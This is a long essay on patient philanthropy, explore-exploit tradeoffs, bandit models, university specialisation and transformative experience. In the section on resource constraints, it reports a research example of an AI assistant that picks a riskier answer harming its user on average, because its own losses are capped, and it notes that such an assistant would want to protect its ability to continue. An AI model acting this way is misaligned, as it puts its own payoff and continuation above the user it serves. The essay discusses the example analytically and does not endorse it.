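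Trammell is cautious about funding research. Research works like an investment only if it improves everything the donor does afterwards by a constant percentage, as an increase in *q* would. Even then, its return has to exceed the interest rate. If a question affects only how a fund will spend its money in a hundred years, and answering it takes twenty years, the fund can wait until year 80 to start the research. At a return of 7%, a million dollars will have become $224 million by then, which pays for a great deal more research. Trammell makes an exception for questions whose answers could change when the donor should give.

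This reasoning is sound for research that money can buy at any time. It is weaker for learning that builds on itself over decades, as moral concern for animals seems to have done, because someone has to write the early arguments before others can improve on them. A donor can rely on others to do the early work on malaria, because many governments pay people to study it, but she has less reason to expect others to do it on the moral importance of hens.

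*Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that people who take the long view shouldn't necessarily save money. Trammell counts some fundraising and recruitment as investment, provided the recruits also invest rather than spend everything the following year.

### What a century of waiting costs

A fund may lose its money or drift from its original purpose. Some medieval religious orders, for example, took vows of poverty but had palaces two hundred years later. From a quick look at institutions founded to last, Trammell very tentatively estimates the combined rate of drift and expropriation at half a percent a year, which gives a fund a 61% chance of surviving a century intact. Trammell points out that uncertainty about the rate improves the odds. A fund that is equally likely to face no such risk or a risk of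 1% a year has the same average rate, but a 68% chance of surviving.

Trammell's rule of thumb is that a donor should spend a share of her assets each year equal to the combined yearly risk of drift, expropriation and human extinction. The rule assumes that the good she does rises with the logarithm of her spending and that she lives at an ordinary time. If the risks add up to 1%, she should give away 1% each year and invest the rest.

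*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) compares giving $10 billion now with giving it in a hundred years. At $5,500 per life, the best health charities could save about 1.8 million people today. Invested at 7% for a century, the money would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are as rich by then as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only 1.16 million people. Bouchard adds that poor people would rather have the money now, since they could invest it themselves if they wanted to.

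Trammell replied that people save too little for their own futures and for their descendants, so a donor who cares about all of them should be more patient than those people would like. Trammell also denied that the argument supports waiting a hundred years in particular. It implies only that giving will probably do more good at some later date, until patient donors provide a large share of the funding. This answers Bouchard's calculation but makes the advice harder to follow, because a donor has to know when to give.

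Bouchard's figures assume that the goal is settled. A donor who isn't sure that saving lives is the right goal has an extra reason to wait, and the r × q model can be used to estimate roughly how strong it is. If the right goal turns out to be as expensive to serve as saving lives, better knowledge would have to make her money 1.57 times as effective to make up for the lives lost by waiting. If she is 60% sure of her goal today, she would have to be at least 94% sure in a century. If the fund has a 61% chance of surviving, knowledge would have to make the money 2.6 times as effective, which is impossible for someone who is already 60% sure. A donor who is only 30% sure of her likeliest goal could still gain by waiting if she expected to become at least 78% sure.

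An investment fund also serves some goals better than others. If a donor's true goal is to help people who are alive today, money that arrives in a century is useless to her. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Of the 377 who answered a question about how they weigh the future, 44% gave it the same weight as the present, while 10% discounted it by 5% a year or more. At 5% a year, a benefit a century away counts for less than a hundredth of the same benefit now. Someone who finds both attitudes plausible can't assume that saving serves both.

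The same paper models two donors who support one cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, the impatient donor provides all the funding until a certain date, and the patient donor provides all of it afterwards. A patient donor among impatient ones should therefore give nothing for now. If she provides only a tiny share of the cause's funding, a law requiring her to pay out a minimum each year could be almost as bad for her as confiscation. Research probably works similarly. When many others are studying a question, a donor can save now and read their results later, but if everyone saves, there will be no results to read.

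### Saving for an intelligence explosion

By 2026 the debate had moved to a much shorter timescale. In the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who both work at the research group, discuss donors who expect AI to speed up research dramatically. They suggest that such a donor might see her investments grow 10 to 100 times and could then direct AI researchers to neglected subjects such as population ethics. Waiting would give her more money and make it much cheaper to find out how to use it, although they think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

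In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) replies that large donors should give 30% to 50% of their current budgets before the end of 2029, rather than the 5% in MacAskill's draft estimate. Other donors also own shares in AI companies, so their money will grow just as fast. Someone with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding in her field. In a few years she might have $10 billion, but if others in the field are giving a trillion a year, her share would fall to about 1%.

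This objection is a good one when donors compete, for example over elections, because a donor's influence then depends on her share of the spending. It is weaker for research, where donors seldom compete, though later researchers may find fewer easy questions left.

Carol N also argues that giving now provides information and practice. Donors can learn which of their grants worked, and new organisations need years to work out what to do and to earn people's trust. MacAskill similarly worries that giving well may depend on real-world lessons that come one after another and that AI labour cannot speed up. If so, a donor who saves everything for the crucial years will have a great deal of money by then but know little more than she does today about how to use it.

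A LessWrong post, *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, argues that donors face a deadline. They will know more later, but new projects will then have much less time to get started, so this may be the moment earlier donors were waiting for. The writer still half hopes that people who own a lot of AI shares will wait, because these owners are probably wrong about which projects matter. In the model's terms, their *q* is so low that spending their *r* quickly would do little good.

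The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter on Carol N's post, calls saving for this purpose "a really bad bet". He expects that, by the time donors spend the money, either humanity will already have lost or funding will be abundant. Carol N traces the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value. A donor who shares this belief worries relatively less about extinction and more about what survivors will do, and she may know better how to influence that once the explosion has begun.

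Some donors have enough money that the amount each cause can absorb matters. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic hold perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors with that much could fully fund several small causes at once without needing to know which was the right one. Among causes that could each absorb the whole sum, choosing the wrong one would cost more than it ever has.

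### Survival first and reflection later

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or any other permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It could then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best, a period Ord calls the long reflection, before trying to bring that future about. Ord doesn't require everyone to agree by the end, only that people be confident enough to avoid irreversible mistakes.

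Here *r* is survival, which humanity needs for almost any goal. Suppose humanity has an 85% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 20% of what it could, because it would pursue the wrong goals. Its expected result is 17% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise that to 20%, while getting its goals exactly right would raise it to 85%. MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025) is based on this kind of reasoning, and Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* presents the series as a complement to work on avoiding catastrophe.

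On those figures, humanity seems to have more to gain from reflection than from safety. It still makes sense to put safety first, as Ord does, because humanity can reflect later only if it survives. Security also gives humanity time for a long inquiry. The following comparison of three plans assumes that a thousand years of reflection would raise the value of the future from 20% to 80% of the best possible.

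| Plan | Chance of surviving it | Value if humanity survives | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the future at once by present values | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Reflect for 1,000 years at an extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 37% | 80% | 29% |
| Spend 100 years cutting the risk to 0.001% a year, then reflect for 1,000 years | 90% | 80% | 72% |

The top row is generous because it assumes that settling the future ends all risk immediately. The comparison also depends on how much reflection helps. If a thousand years of it would raise the value only from 20% to 25%, the slowest plan would give 22%, hardly better than acting at once. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), doubt that most people would come to share the correct moral view even under good conditions. People who never agree could still bargain, but more time to think would then add less than Ord's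 proposal needs.

On some moral views, waiting does harm. If hens matter, for example, a long reflection that leaves farming as it is will keep billions more of them in cages. This doesn't defeat the proposal, because humanity can change farming without settling the whole future. But it does mean the reflection should cover only irreversible decisions, and people will have to act on their best guess about the rest.

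An intelligence explosion could force people to make irreversible decisions within a few years, such as who may claim resources in space or whether digital minds have rights. A government or company that is sure of its values has little reason to wait while everyone else reflects, and an authority strong enough to stop it could impose its own values. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (2026) sets a more modest target than a finished plan for the future. Forethought describes such a target as a state of the world "very likely to lead to a very good future".

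MacAskill also suggests locking in a process for making decisions rather than the decisions themselves. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which MacAskill sees as having locked in a process that left room for experiment. People would still have to choose the process before they had reflected, and a bad one could be hard to replace. But groups with very different goals may find it easier to agree on how to decide than on what to do.

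Some agreements benefit everyone only while nobody knows how things will turn out, so they become impossible once people know more. Moorhouse, in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, presents these as an exception to the common view that humanity should put off lasting agreements until it has reflected at length. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of ending up in control of all the resources in space, and each values resources in proportion to the square root of its share. If they agree now to split everything equally, each gets 71% of what full control would be worth to it. If they wait, each gets everything or nothing, which averages 50%, and the winner has no reason to share. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a single agent choosing alone. The two groups should sign before they find out which of them will win, even if neither yet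 knows what it would do with its half.

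## Learning by trying: the explore-exploit tradeoff

A donor can study her goals before pursuing one, but people often find out what they want by pursuing it. A woman who teaches for a year learns whether she likes teaching, and she also helps some children learn to read. Exploring means choosing an option partly to learn how good it is, and exploiting means choosing the one that already seems best.

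### Slot machines and sealed boxes

The standard model of this tradeoff is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler wants to win as much as possible in total from several machines. Each machine's payouts are random, with their own average. She doesn't know these averages and can learn about a machine only by playing it.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, show why a gambler shouldn't just play the machine with the best record. Suppose three machines pay out on 90%, 80% and 70% of plays, and she starts out expecting 50% from each. If she tries the worst machine first and wins twice, it will look better than the two she hasn't touched. She will keep playing it, her estimate will settle near 70%, and she will never discover that the others pay out more often.

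In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins solved one version of the problem exactly. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) summarise the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. They illustrate it with a puzzle by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which an agent can open as many boxes as she likes but keep only one prize. She has already found a prize of 10, and each of the two remaining boxes costs 1 to open.

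| Box | Possible prize | Average prize minus cost | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 with probability 1/2, otherwise nothing | 6 | 12 |
| B | 18 with probability 1/5, otherwise nothing | 2.6 | 13 |
| Already open | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A box's index is the prize she would need to hold already for opening the box to be only just worth the cost. A's index is 12, because with 12 in hand she would have a 1/2 chance of gaining 2, which is worth exactly the 1 she pays. B's is 13, because with 13 in hand she would have a 1/5 chance of gaining 5. She always takes the option with the highest index, so she opens B, keeps the 18 if she finds it, and otherwise opens A. This earns her 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 if she starts with A and 10 if she stops now. Opening the boxes is worthwhile despite their low average prizes because she can ignore an empty box and still take the 10, and the good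 prizes are far enough above 10 to justify the cost.

*The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026) defines the index of a machine that pays repeatedly as the charge per play at which the gambler is indifferent between playing on and quitting. Always playing the machine with the highest index is the best strategy if she plays forever and discounts later winnings at a constant rate, and if the machines are independent and change only when played.

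Scully and Terenin warn that this result is fragile. If the agent could open only one more box, she should open A, which gives 11 on average, rather than B, which gives 10.6. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, studies problems of this kind, where someone has a fixed budget for trying things and then makes one final choice. A student with two free summers before she applies to university faces such a problem, and the Gittins index isn't the best rule for her.

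Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, is a simpler method. For each option, the agent draws a success rate at random, with each rate's chance of being drawn matching how likely she thinks it is. She picks the option with the highest draw, sees how it turns out, updates her beliefs and starts again. Her chance of choosing an option therefore equals the probability she gives to its being the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, one option has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, another 400 times in 1,000, and a third twice in five. She would choose the first about 82% of the time, the third 18% of the time, and the second almost never. The second and third have both succeeded 40% of the time, but a few more trials could change her mind only about the third, which has barely been tested, like Askell's untested coin.

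### When the unknown is one's own taste

The gambler knows she wants money and doesn't know which machine will provide it. The same mathematics works if what she doesn't know is how much she will enjoy something. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models a person who learns how much she likes a thing by consuming it. If she consumes *c* today and will choose from menu *A* tomorrow, her prospects are worth

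W(c, A) = E[u(c)] + δ × E[max₍ₐ in A₎ E(u(a) | u(c))]

Here E[u(c)] is how much she expects to enjoy *c*, δ is the weight she gives to tomorrow, and E(u(a) | u(c)) is how much she will expect to enjoy *a* once she knows how much she enjoyed *c*. The last term resembles Kreps's value of a menu, except that in Kreps's model she learns her taste whatever she does, while here what she learns depends on what she has tried.

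Cooke's example is a commuter who knows how she feels about the bus but has never taken an Uber. She thinks the bus is probably better. If she will be walking to a new job from tomorrow, she takes the bus today, because she would have no use for anything she learned from an Uber ride. If she then hears that she will be at her present job for a few more weeks, she takes an Uber home. Her opinion of the two hasn't changed, but she now expects to face the same choice again. Someone watching her might wrongly conclude that she had started to prefer Uber.

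The commuter example also shows when flexibility is worth having. If she takes the bus today, she would be just as happy to commit to it for tomorrow, since she will have learned nothing that could change her mind, but if she tries Uber, she wants to keep both options open. For people who can learn only by trying, keeping an option open is worthless if they never try it or anything like it. This doesn't apply to the couple with the spare bedroom, who can learn just by waiting.

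In *Learning the Krepsian State*, Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016) assume that experience is less informative than it is in Cooke's model. A person learns only which of two things she prefers, and normally has to consume both to find out. One of their examples is a new researcher who can't tell where her talents lie until she has worked in several areas. On this view, the student who spends her summer on a hospital ward still won't know whether she prefers medicine to music, and will also need to spend time in an orchestra. In Cooke's model, she would at least know how much medicine is worth to her. Real students probably fall somewhere between the two models.

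She may be able to skip some trials if her tastes are related. Piermont and colleagues describe a buyer who is sure that if she prefers a PC to a Mac, she will also prefer an Android phone to an iPhone. If she tries both computers and prefers the PC, she knows which phone to buy, but if she prefers the Mac, she still has to find out which phone she likes better. A small trial can therefore help with a larger choice. A student might learn a good deal about nursing, and a little about medicine, from a month as a care assistant. But when tastes are related, the options no longer meet the condition of independence, so the Gittins index may not give her the best order in which to try them.

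*Preference Discovery* criticises theories like these for paying too little attention to whether people ever finish learning. Some assume that people give up almost nothing to learn, which guarantees that they eventually know all their tastes. But someone may stop after one bad week. The paper also cites evidence that people are poor at predicting their own happiness. This makes trying things more useful compared with thinking about them, but it can also stop people from trying something they wrongly expect to hate.

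In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with music. People chose repeatedly between musical styles, which were either all familiar or all unfamiliar to them, and reported how satisfied they were after each choice. In the best-fitting model, people explored at random, but less over time. Those with unfamiliar styles explored more at the start, as one would expect if they were learning their tastes. Both groups were still exploring at the end, which is harder to explain by learning alone. The models allow for people getting tired of what they have just heard, and people may want a change of music even when they know what they like. Trying something to find out whether one likes it can also change how much one likes it.

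### A known occupation and an untried one

Suppose a woman's current job is worth 0.6 a year to her. Another job, which she has never tried, has a 40% chance of being worth 1 a year and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. She would find out which by working in it for a year.

On average the untried occupation is worth only 0.4 a year, so she would never take it if she couldn't learn from it. But if it turns out badly, she can go back. In every year after the trial she can expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. If she has *n* years left to work, trying it first gives her

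0.4 + 0.76(n − 1) = 0.76n − 0.36

and staying where she is gives her 0.6n.

| Years left | Staying | Trying first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.24 |
| 40 | 24.00 | 30.04 |

If she tries, she can expect to lose 0.2 in the first year and gain 0.16 in every later one, so trying is worthwhile if she has at least three years left. Over forty years she can expect about 25% more than if she had stayed. Most people in her position would still come back after a wasted year, but this wouldn't show that they had been wrong to try. She has no reason to wait, because she loses 0.16 for every year she delays, or 3.2 if she delays from age 25 to 45.

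The Gittins index gives the same advice for someone who discounts the future and never retires. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) states it as a ratio. The agent picks the rule for quitting that gives her the most discounted reward per unit of discounted time. Here the best rule is to quit after a year if the occupation is worth nothing and otherwise to stay for good. If next year counts γ times as much as this year, the index is

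0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.95 this is 0.93, so she should try the new occupation unless her present one is worth more than that a year, even though the new one is worth only 0.4 on average. Her present one is worth 0.6, so she should stay only if next year counts for less than about 56% as much as this year.

Thompson sampling does slightly worse. She would have a 40% chance of trying the new occupation each year until she had tried it once, so she would wait a year and a half on average and lose 0.24. The method also doesn't account for how much time she has left, so in the year before she retires she would still have a 40% chance of starting something new, when she could no longer use what she learned.

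### Training is neither exploring nor exploiting

Working in either occupation is exploring, exploiting or both. Saving is a third activity that yields nothing today and doesn't help her learn which occupation suits her, but makes later years more productive.

Suppose she can spend one year training. She gets nothing that year, but the training raises what she gets afterwards by 10%. It may be general and help in both occupations, or specialised and help in only one.

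| Plan for forty years | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Stay in the known occupation, no training | 24.00 |
| Train for the known occupation, then stay in it | 25.74 |
| Try the untried occupation first, no training | 30.04 |
| General training first, then try | 32.21 |
| Try first, then train for whichever she keeps | 32.17 |
| Specialised training for the known occupation, then try the other | 30.65 |
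| Specialised training for the untried occupation, then try it | 30.84 |

If the training is general, its timing hardly matters. Training first is better by 0.04, because it raises the value of the trial year by 10%. If the training is specialised, she should try the other occupation first. If she trains for her present occupation and then tries the other, she has a 40% chance of leaving the occupation she trained for. She could then retrain, which would raise her total to 31.73, but waiting to train would still have been better. Training in advance for the untried occupation is also worse than waiting, and gives 31.81 if she can retrain after a failed trial.

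Specialised investment should therefore follow exploration, while general investment can come before or after it. Training and trying are also complements, like saving and studying in the earlier model. Trying alone adds 6.04 to what she would get by staying, training alone adds 1.74, and the two together add 8.21.

Trying a new occupation and training for one take different amounts of time to become worthwhile. With *m* years left in a settled occupation, training gives her 1.1(*m* − 1) years' worth of work instead of *m*, so it is worthwhile only if she has more than eleven years left. A woman with eight years left should try the new occupation but not train for anything. If training raised her yields by 50%, she would need just over three years, so the threshold depends heavily on how much training raises her yields.

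The Gittins index solves problems in which each choice changes only the option chosen. General training doesn't fit because it improves both occupations at once. To include saving, one needs a model that keeps track of what the agent has.

### Limited budgets and the risk of ruin

Bandits with knapsacks are bandit problems with a budget. In the standard version, as Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) describe it in *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, every choice uses up some of the agent's resources, and the process ends when any one of them runs out. Their own version also lets resources grow. One choice, the "null arm", earns no reward but refills the budget on average. Choosing it is saving as a separate activity, like the year of training.

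When the most rewarding option uses up a resource, the proposed solution is to keep a reserve. The agent saves when her budget is below a threshold and spends when it is above. The threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds left, so it starts high and falls to zero by the end. If she ran out early, she would miss out on many rounds, but anything left over at the end is wasted. If the best option refills the budget by itself, as a well-paid job does for someone who loves it, she hardly needs to save separately.

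Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, object that many people have no such safe way to refill their budget. They study a gambler who can lose money on her choices and must stop for good if she runs out. Even a cautious gambler can't eliminate this risk. If she starts with 3 and is equally likely to win or lose 1 each round, she has a one-in-eight chance of going broke in the first three rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem she would explore in the early rounds, but here she must first exploit whatever looks good to have enough money to explore later. Riou and colleagues call this an "exploitation-exploration-exploitation dilemma".

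The risk of ruin changes the career example a good deal. Suppose that if the trial fails and the woman has no savings, there is a chance *x* that she can't return to her old occupation and gets nothing for the rest of her working life. Trying at once is then worth 30.04 − 14.04*x* over forty years. Saving for a year first is worth 29.28 if it removes the risk but has no other benefit.

| Chance of ruin after a failed trial | Try at once | Save for a year, then try | Never try |
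|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.04 | 29.28 | 24 |
| 10% | 28.64 | 29.28 | 24 |
| 50% | 23.02 | 29.28 | 24 |
| 100% | 16.00 | 29.28 | 24 |

Saving first is better if the chance of ruin is more than about 5%. If it is above 43%, she should never try the new occupation without savings, but should still try it once she has them. The risk of ruin is a much stronger reason to put resources before learning than the 0.04 gain from doing general training first, but it justifies saving only as much as she needs to survive a failed trial.

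People can also limit what they risk as they go. *SHPRR* (2026) considers an explorer with an allowance for falling short of some baseline, such as her present income. Each result below the baseline reduces the allowance, and each result above it increases the allowance. A freelance designer, for example, could take unusual commissions and use the profit from the good ones to cover the bad ones. The explorer also has a limited number of trials, because otherwise one reliable source of income could let her experiment forever.

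The threat of ruin doesn't always make agents careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose user will leave if his satisfaction, now at 10 points, falls to zero. The assistant has one more answer to give.

| Answer | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the assistant |
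|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so it picks the very detailed answer, even though the user would be better off with the moderate one. If there were more rounds to come, it would also have a reason to protect its ability to continue. Likewise, people have a reason to save before exploring only if they have a future worth protecting and would bear the losses themselves. Someone nearly bankrupt and gambling with borrowed money may prefer the riskiest option.

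### How people explore in experiments

In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the horizon task, which tests whether people explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. Players choose between two slot machines. Each machine's payouts vary around its own average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. A game lasts five or ten rounds, but the experimenters dictate the first four choices, so players have either one free choice or six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a player with one free choice can't benefit from anything she learns, while a player with six can use the early ones to find out about the machine she knows less well.

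The four dictated choices also control what players know. In some games they see three payouts from one machine and one from the other, and in others they see two from each. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* describes how researchers use this difference to measure two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration is how much more often players pick the less familiar machine when they have six choices instead of one. Random exploration is how much more often they pick the machine with the lower average, again with six choices instead of one, when they have seen two payouts from each. Wilson and colleagues found that people explore in both ways.

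Directed and random exploration seem to work separately. Magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* also supports this separation. The correlation makes sense because people who care little about later rewards have little reason to seek information. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports that older adults do less random exploration.

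Random exploration can be a reasonable strategy. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that in most explore-exploit problems the best choice is too hard to compute, but adding the right amount of randomness can come close to it. Thompson sampling works for much the same reason.

It is less clear whether some people naturally explore more than others. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* found no link between exploration in several bandit tasks and personality or psychiatric measures. In the music experiment, however, people higher in openness explored more. Openness may matter more for choosing music than for collecting points, but two results are not enough to tell.

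These experiments show that people can adjust how much they explore to the time they have left, at least when the task lasts a few minutes and they know they want points. They provide little evidence about whether someone who doesn't know what she wants will give up a good salary for a year to find out.

### Choosing a subject at seventeen or at twenty

British universities provide better evidence on that question. English students apply for a particular subject while still at school and then study little else. Scottish students usually enter a broad faculty and take several subjects for two years before they specialise. Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, used this difference to test whether students learn about their tastes and talents at university or mainly acquire skills.

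The test is how often graduates take jobs unrelated to their degrees. If university mainly provides skills, Scottish graduates should do this more often, because they have spent less time on their subject and lose less by leaving it. If students learn what suits them by trying several subjects, Scottish graduates should do it less often, because fewer of them will have picked the wrong subject.

Malamud compared people who finished their first degrees in 1980 and found that the Scots were about 6 percentage points less likely to switch. About 42% of them did so. About 3% of English students went to Scotland to study and 7% of Scottish students went to England, and undecided English students may have chosen Scotland to put off the decision. Malamud allowed for this in the 6-point estimate by using where students had lived before university to predict where they would study.

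Two further comparisons support the result. Welsh students specialise as early as English ones, and Malamud found no difference in how often the two groups switched. The difference between England and Scotland also disappeared among postgraduates, who specialise from the start in both countries. During their studies, 18% of students in Scotland changed their main subject, compared with 7% in England, so Scots are not simply more reluctant to change direction. They seem to have made the same kind of correction earlier, when they had less to lose.

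This suggests that what students learn by trying several subjects can be worth more than the specialised skills they give up. But it doesn't show how much of what they learn is about their goals. A student might leave physics because she finds it dull or because she keeps failing, and the data can't separate what students learn about their tastes from what they learn about their abilities. Scottish pupils also take more subjects at school, five or six in their final exams compared with two or three in England, so some of the learning may happen before university.

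The results for pay are weaker. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) found, in a survey of 1980 graduates, that those who switched earned about 7% less in their first year of work. The gap was no longer clear six years later. Average pay didn't differ significantly between English and Scottish graduates at either point. In this smaller sample, the difference in switching between English and Scottish graduates also stopped being significant once Malamud allowed for where they worked. Scottish employers may prefer related degrees more strongly, but switchers may also move to find work, which makes the adjusted comparison hard to interpret.

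In the career example, trying first gives about 5% more than specialising first and trying later, so one might have expected the Scots to earn more. Malamud suggests that the benefits may lie in things other than pay, but the graduates' reported satisfaction with their degrees didn't differ significantly either. Malamud also suggests that English graduates can correct their mistakes by switching, which seems more convincing. Likewise, in the career example, specialising in her present occupation too early leaves the woman 1.52 worse off if she can't retrain, but only 0.44 worse off if she can.

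How much people explore also depends on whether employers compete for them. *Incentives to Discover Talent* models workers who can either stay in one field or try several. If talents in different fields follow the same normal distribution, trying several is efficient no matter how well the first one goes. Competition between employers encourages workers to try several fields, while a single dominant employer pushes them to specialise. Specialising makes more sense if workers also build skills on the job, as in the example with training.

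Malamud thinks the best system would let students decide when to specialise, as American universities largely do, provided students know enough to experiment sensibly. The sociologist Martin Trow questioned whether they do, and argued that American undergraduates often experiment too much and end up with an incoherent set of courses.

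## When inquiry changes the values it was meant to find

Malamud treated university as a place where students discover what suits them, but two years of philosophy may also make someone like philosophy. A student who leaves with new goals hasn't necessarily learned which goals she had when she arrived. The case for gathering information, including Good's theorem, assumes that there is an answer to find and that looking for it doesn't change it. Either assumption may be false when the question is what one values.

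### Experiences that change the person who has them

The philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices such as whether to have a child. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) describes two ways an experience can change someone. It can teach her what something is like when she had no other way of finding out, and it can change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and argues that people can't choose such experiences rationally in the usual way. Villiger's survey of the debate, also titled *Transformative Experience* (2024), sets out the assumptions behind the argument, which runs roughly as follows.

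1. To choose rationally, a person works out each option's expected value and picks the highest.
2. In a personal choice, part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for her to live it. Paul calls this subjective value, and it may be large enough to outweigh everything else.
3. She can assess subjective value only by imagining herself living the outcome.
4. She can't imagine a kind of experience that she has never had.

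In Paul's example, a childless woman therefore can't put a value on becoming a parent, so she can't compare it with staying as she is. She also can't go back once she has a child. The woman with the untried occupation could go back after a bad year, and she knew from the start that the occupation had a 40% chance of being worth 1 a year.

Most replies attack the third premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a mystery box, an example by Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa. Everyone who has looked inside enjoyed it, but nobody can say what it was like. Looking still seems sensible. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) argues more generally that a person needs to know how much she will like an experience, not what it is like, and that other people can give her evidence of how much she will like it.

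Paul objects that someone who relies on such evidence gives up some of her autonomy. In Paul's example, Sally has always believed a child would make her happy, but decides against having one because studies suggest she would be happier without. Bykvist sees nothing wrong with this. If Sally wanted a child in order to be happy, she is only using what she has learned to get what she wants. That seems right, though it assumes that she was after happiness.

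Testimony has other limits. Sarah Moss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, points out that averages can mislead people who are unusual. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who plans to decline one shouldn't assume she has a 50% chance of feeling the same. And people who have had a transformative experience may like it only because it changed them. All of Paul's imaginary vampires recommend becoming a vampire, but that may be because Dracula's bite changed what they want.

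Suppose the untried occupation's 40% chance of success consists of a 20% chance that the work suits the woman's present goals and a 20% chance that doing it gives her new goals, which it then suits. In the second case she will stay for forty years in an occupation that is worth nothing by her present goals.

| Plan for forty years | Judged by the goals she ends up with | Judged by her present goals |
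|---|---|---|
| Stay in the known occupation | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Try the other first | 30.04 | 22.04 |

By her present goals, she should try it only if being won over accounts for less than about 15 of the 40 percentage points. She can't find this out by asking people in the occupation, because those it suited and those it changed will both say they are happy.

She could instead ask what she would like to want. If she would be glad to become someone who loves this work, she can count the change as a success. Paul's own solution also relies on a higher-order preference. She thinks people should ask whether they want to discover what a new life would be like and who they would become, whether or not it turned out well. But Villiger notes that this doesn't help someone choosing between two transformative experiences, such as parenthood and the army, and Bykvist admits to having no interest in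 such discoveries. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration does more to distinguish one change from another. Someone who takes a wine course because she hopes to come to appreciate wine has only a vague idea of her goal, but it is enough for her to know that she wants this change and not another.

Richard Pettigrew proposes giving weight to the preferences of past, present and future selves. In a simple version with only the two columns above, the woman should try the new occupation unless her present goals get more than about 75% of the weight. Paul replies that this treats her future self like somebody else. A more practical difficulty is that she can't learn what the weights should be from any fact about the occupation.

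None of this is much of a reason to stockpile resources. If a woman can learn what parenthood is like only by experiencing it, ten years of saving won't teach her and may leave her too old to have a child. If she can learn enough from other people's accounts, she can gather those in a few weeks. Money is useful when it makes a trial easier to reverse, as the fare home does for an emigrant, but it won't restore the values she had before she left. Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends taking small steps, such as living together before marrying. This is good advice for sudden changes but helps less with gradual ones, because a couple may want quite different things from life after thirty years together, even if no single step changed them noticeably.

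### Values that are partly made

Thinking can change people too. If a person's real values are the ones she would hold if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought everything through, inquiry can find them only if such thinking would always lead her to the same values. Someone who resolves to get fit may discover that marathon runners and sprinters are fit in different ways. She can learn all about both, and still no fact will determine which kind of fitness she meant. "Doing good" may be similarly indeterminate once it has to cover questions such as whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence.

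People can approach such questions with an open mind, conservatively, or somewhere in between. In open-minded reflection, a person learns as much as she can and puts off forming convictions. In conservative reflection, she treats some convictions as her own and guards them against being argued away. Someone entirely conservative has nothing to gain from further thought. Someone entirely open-minded must eventually become more conservative to reach any conclusion.

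If there is a moral truth on which good reasoners would agree, the time to form convictions is when one knows enough to see it. If there isn't, no single time is right for everyone. Someone who has read one book on the subject has good reason to stay open-minded, because she may be unaware of many of the possibilities. Someone who understands the alternatives and has found one she wants to live by has less reason, because reopening the question could make her lose it without bringing her closer to a truth.

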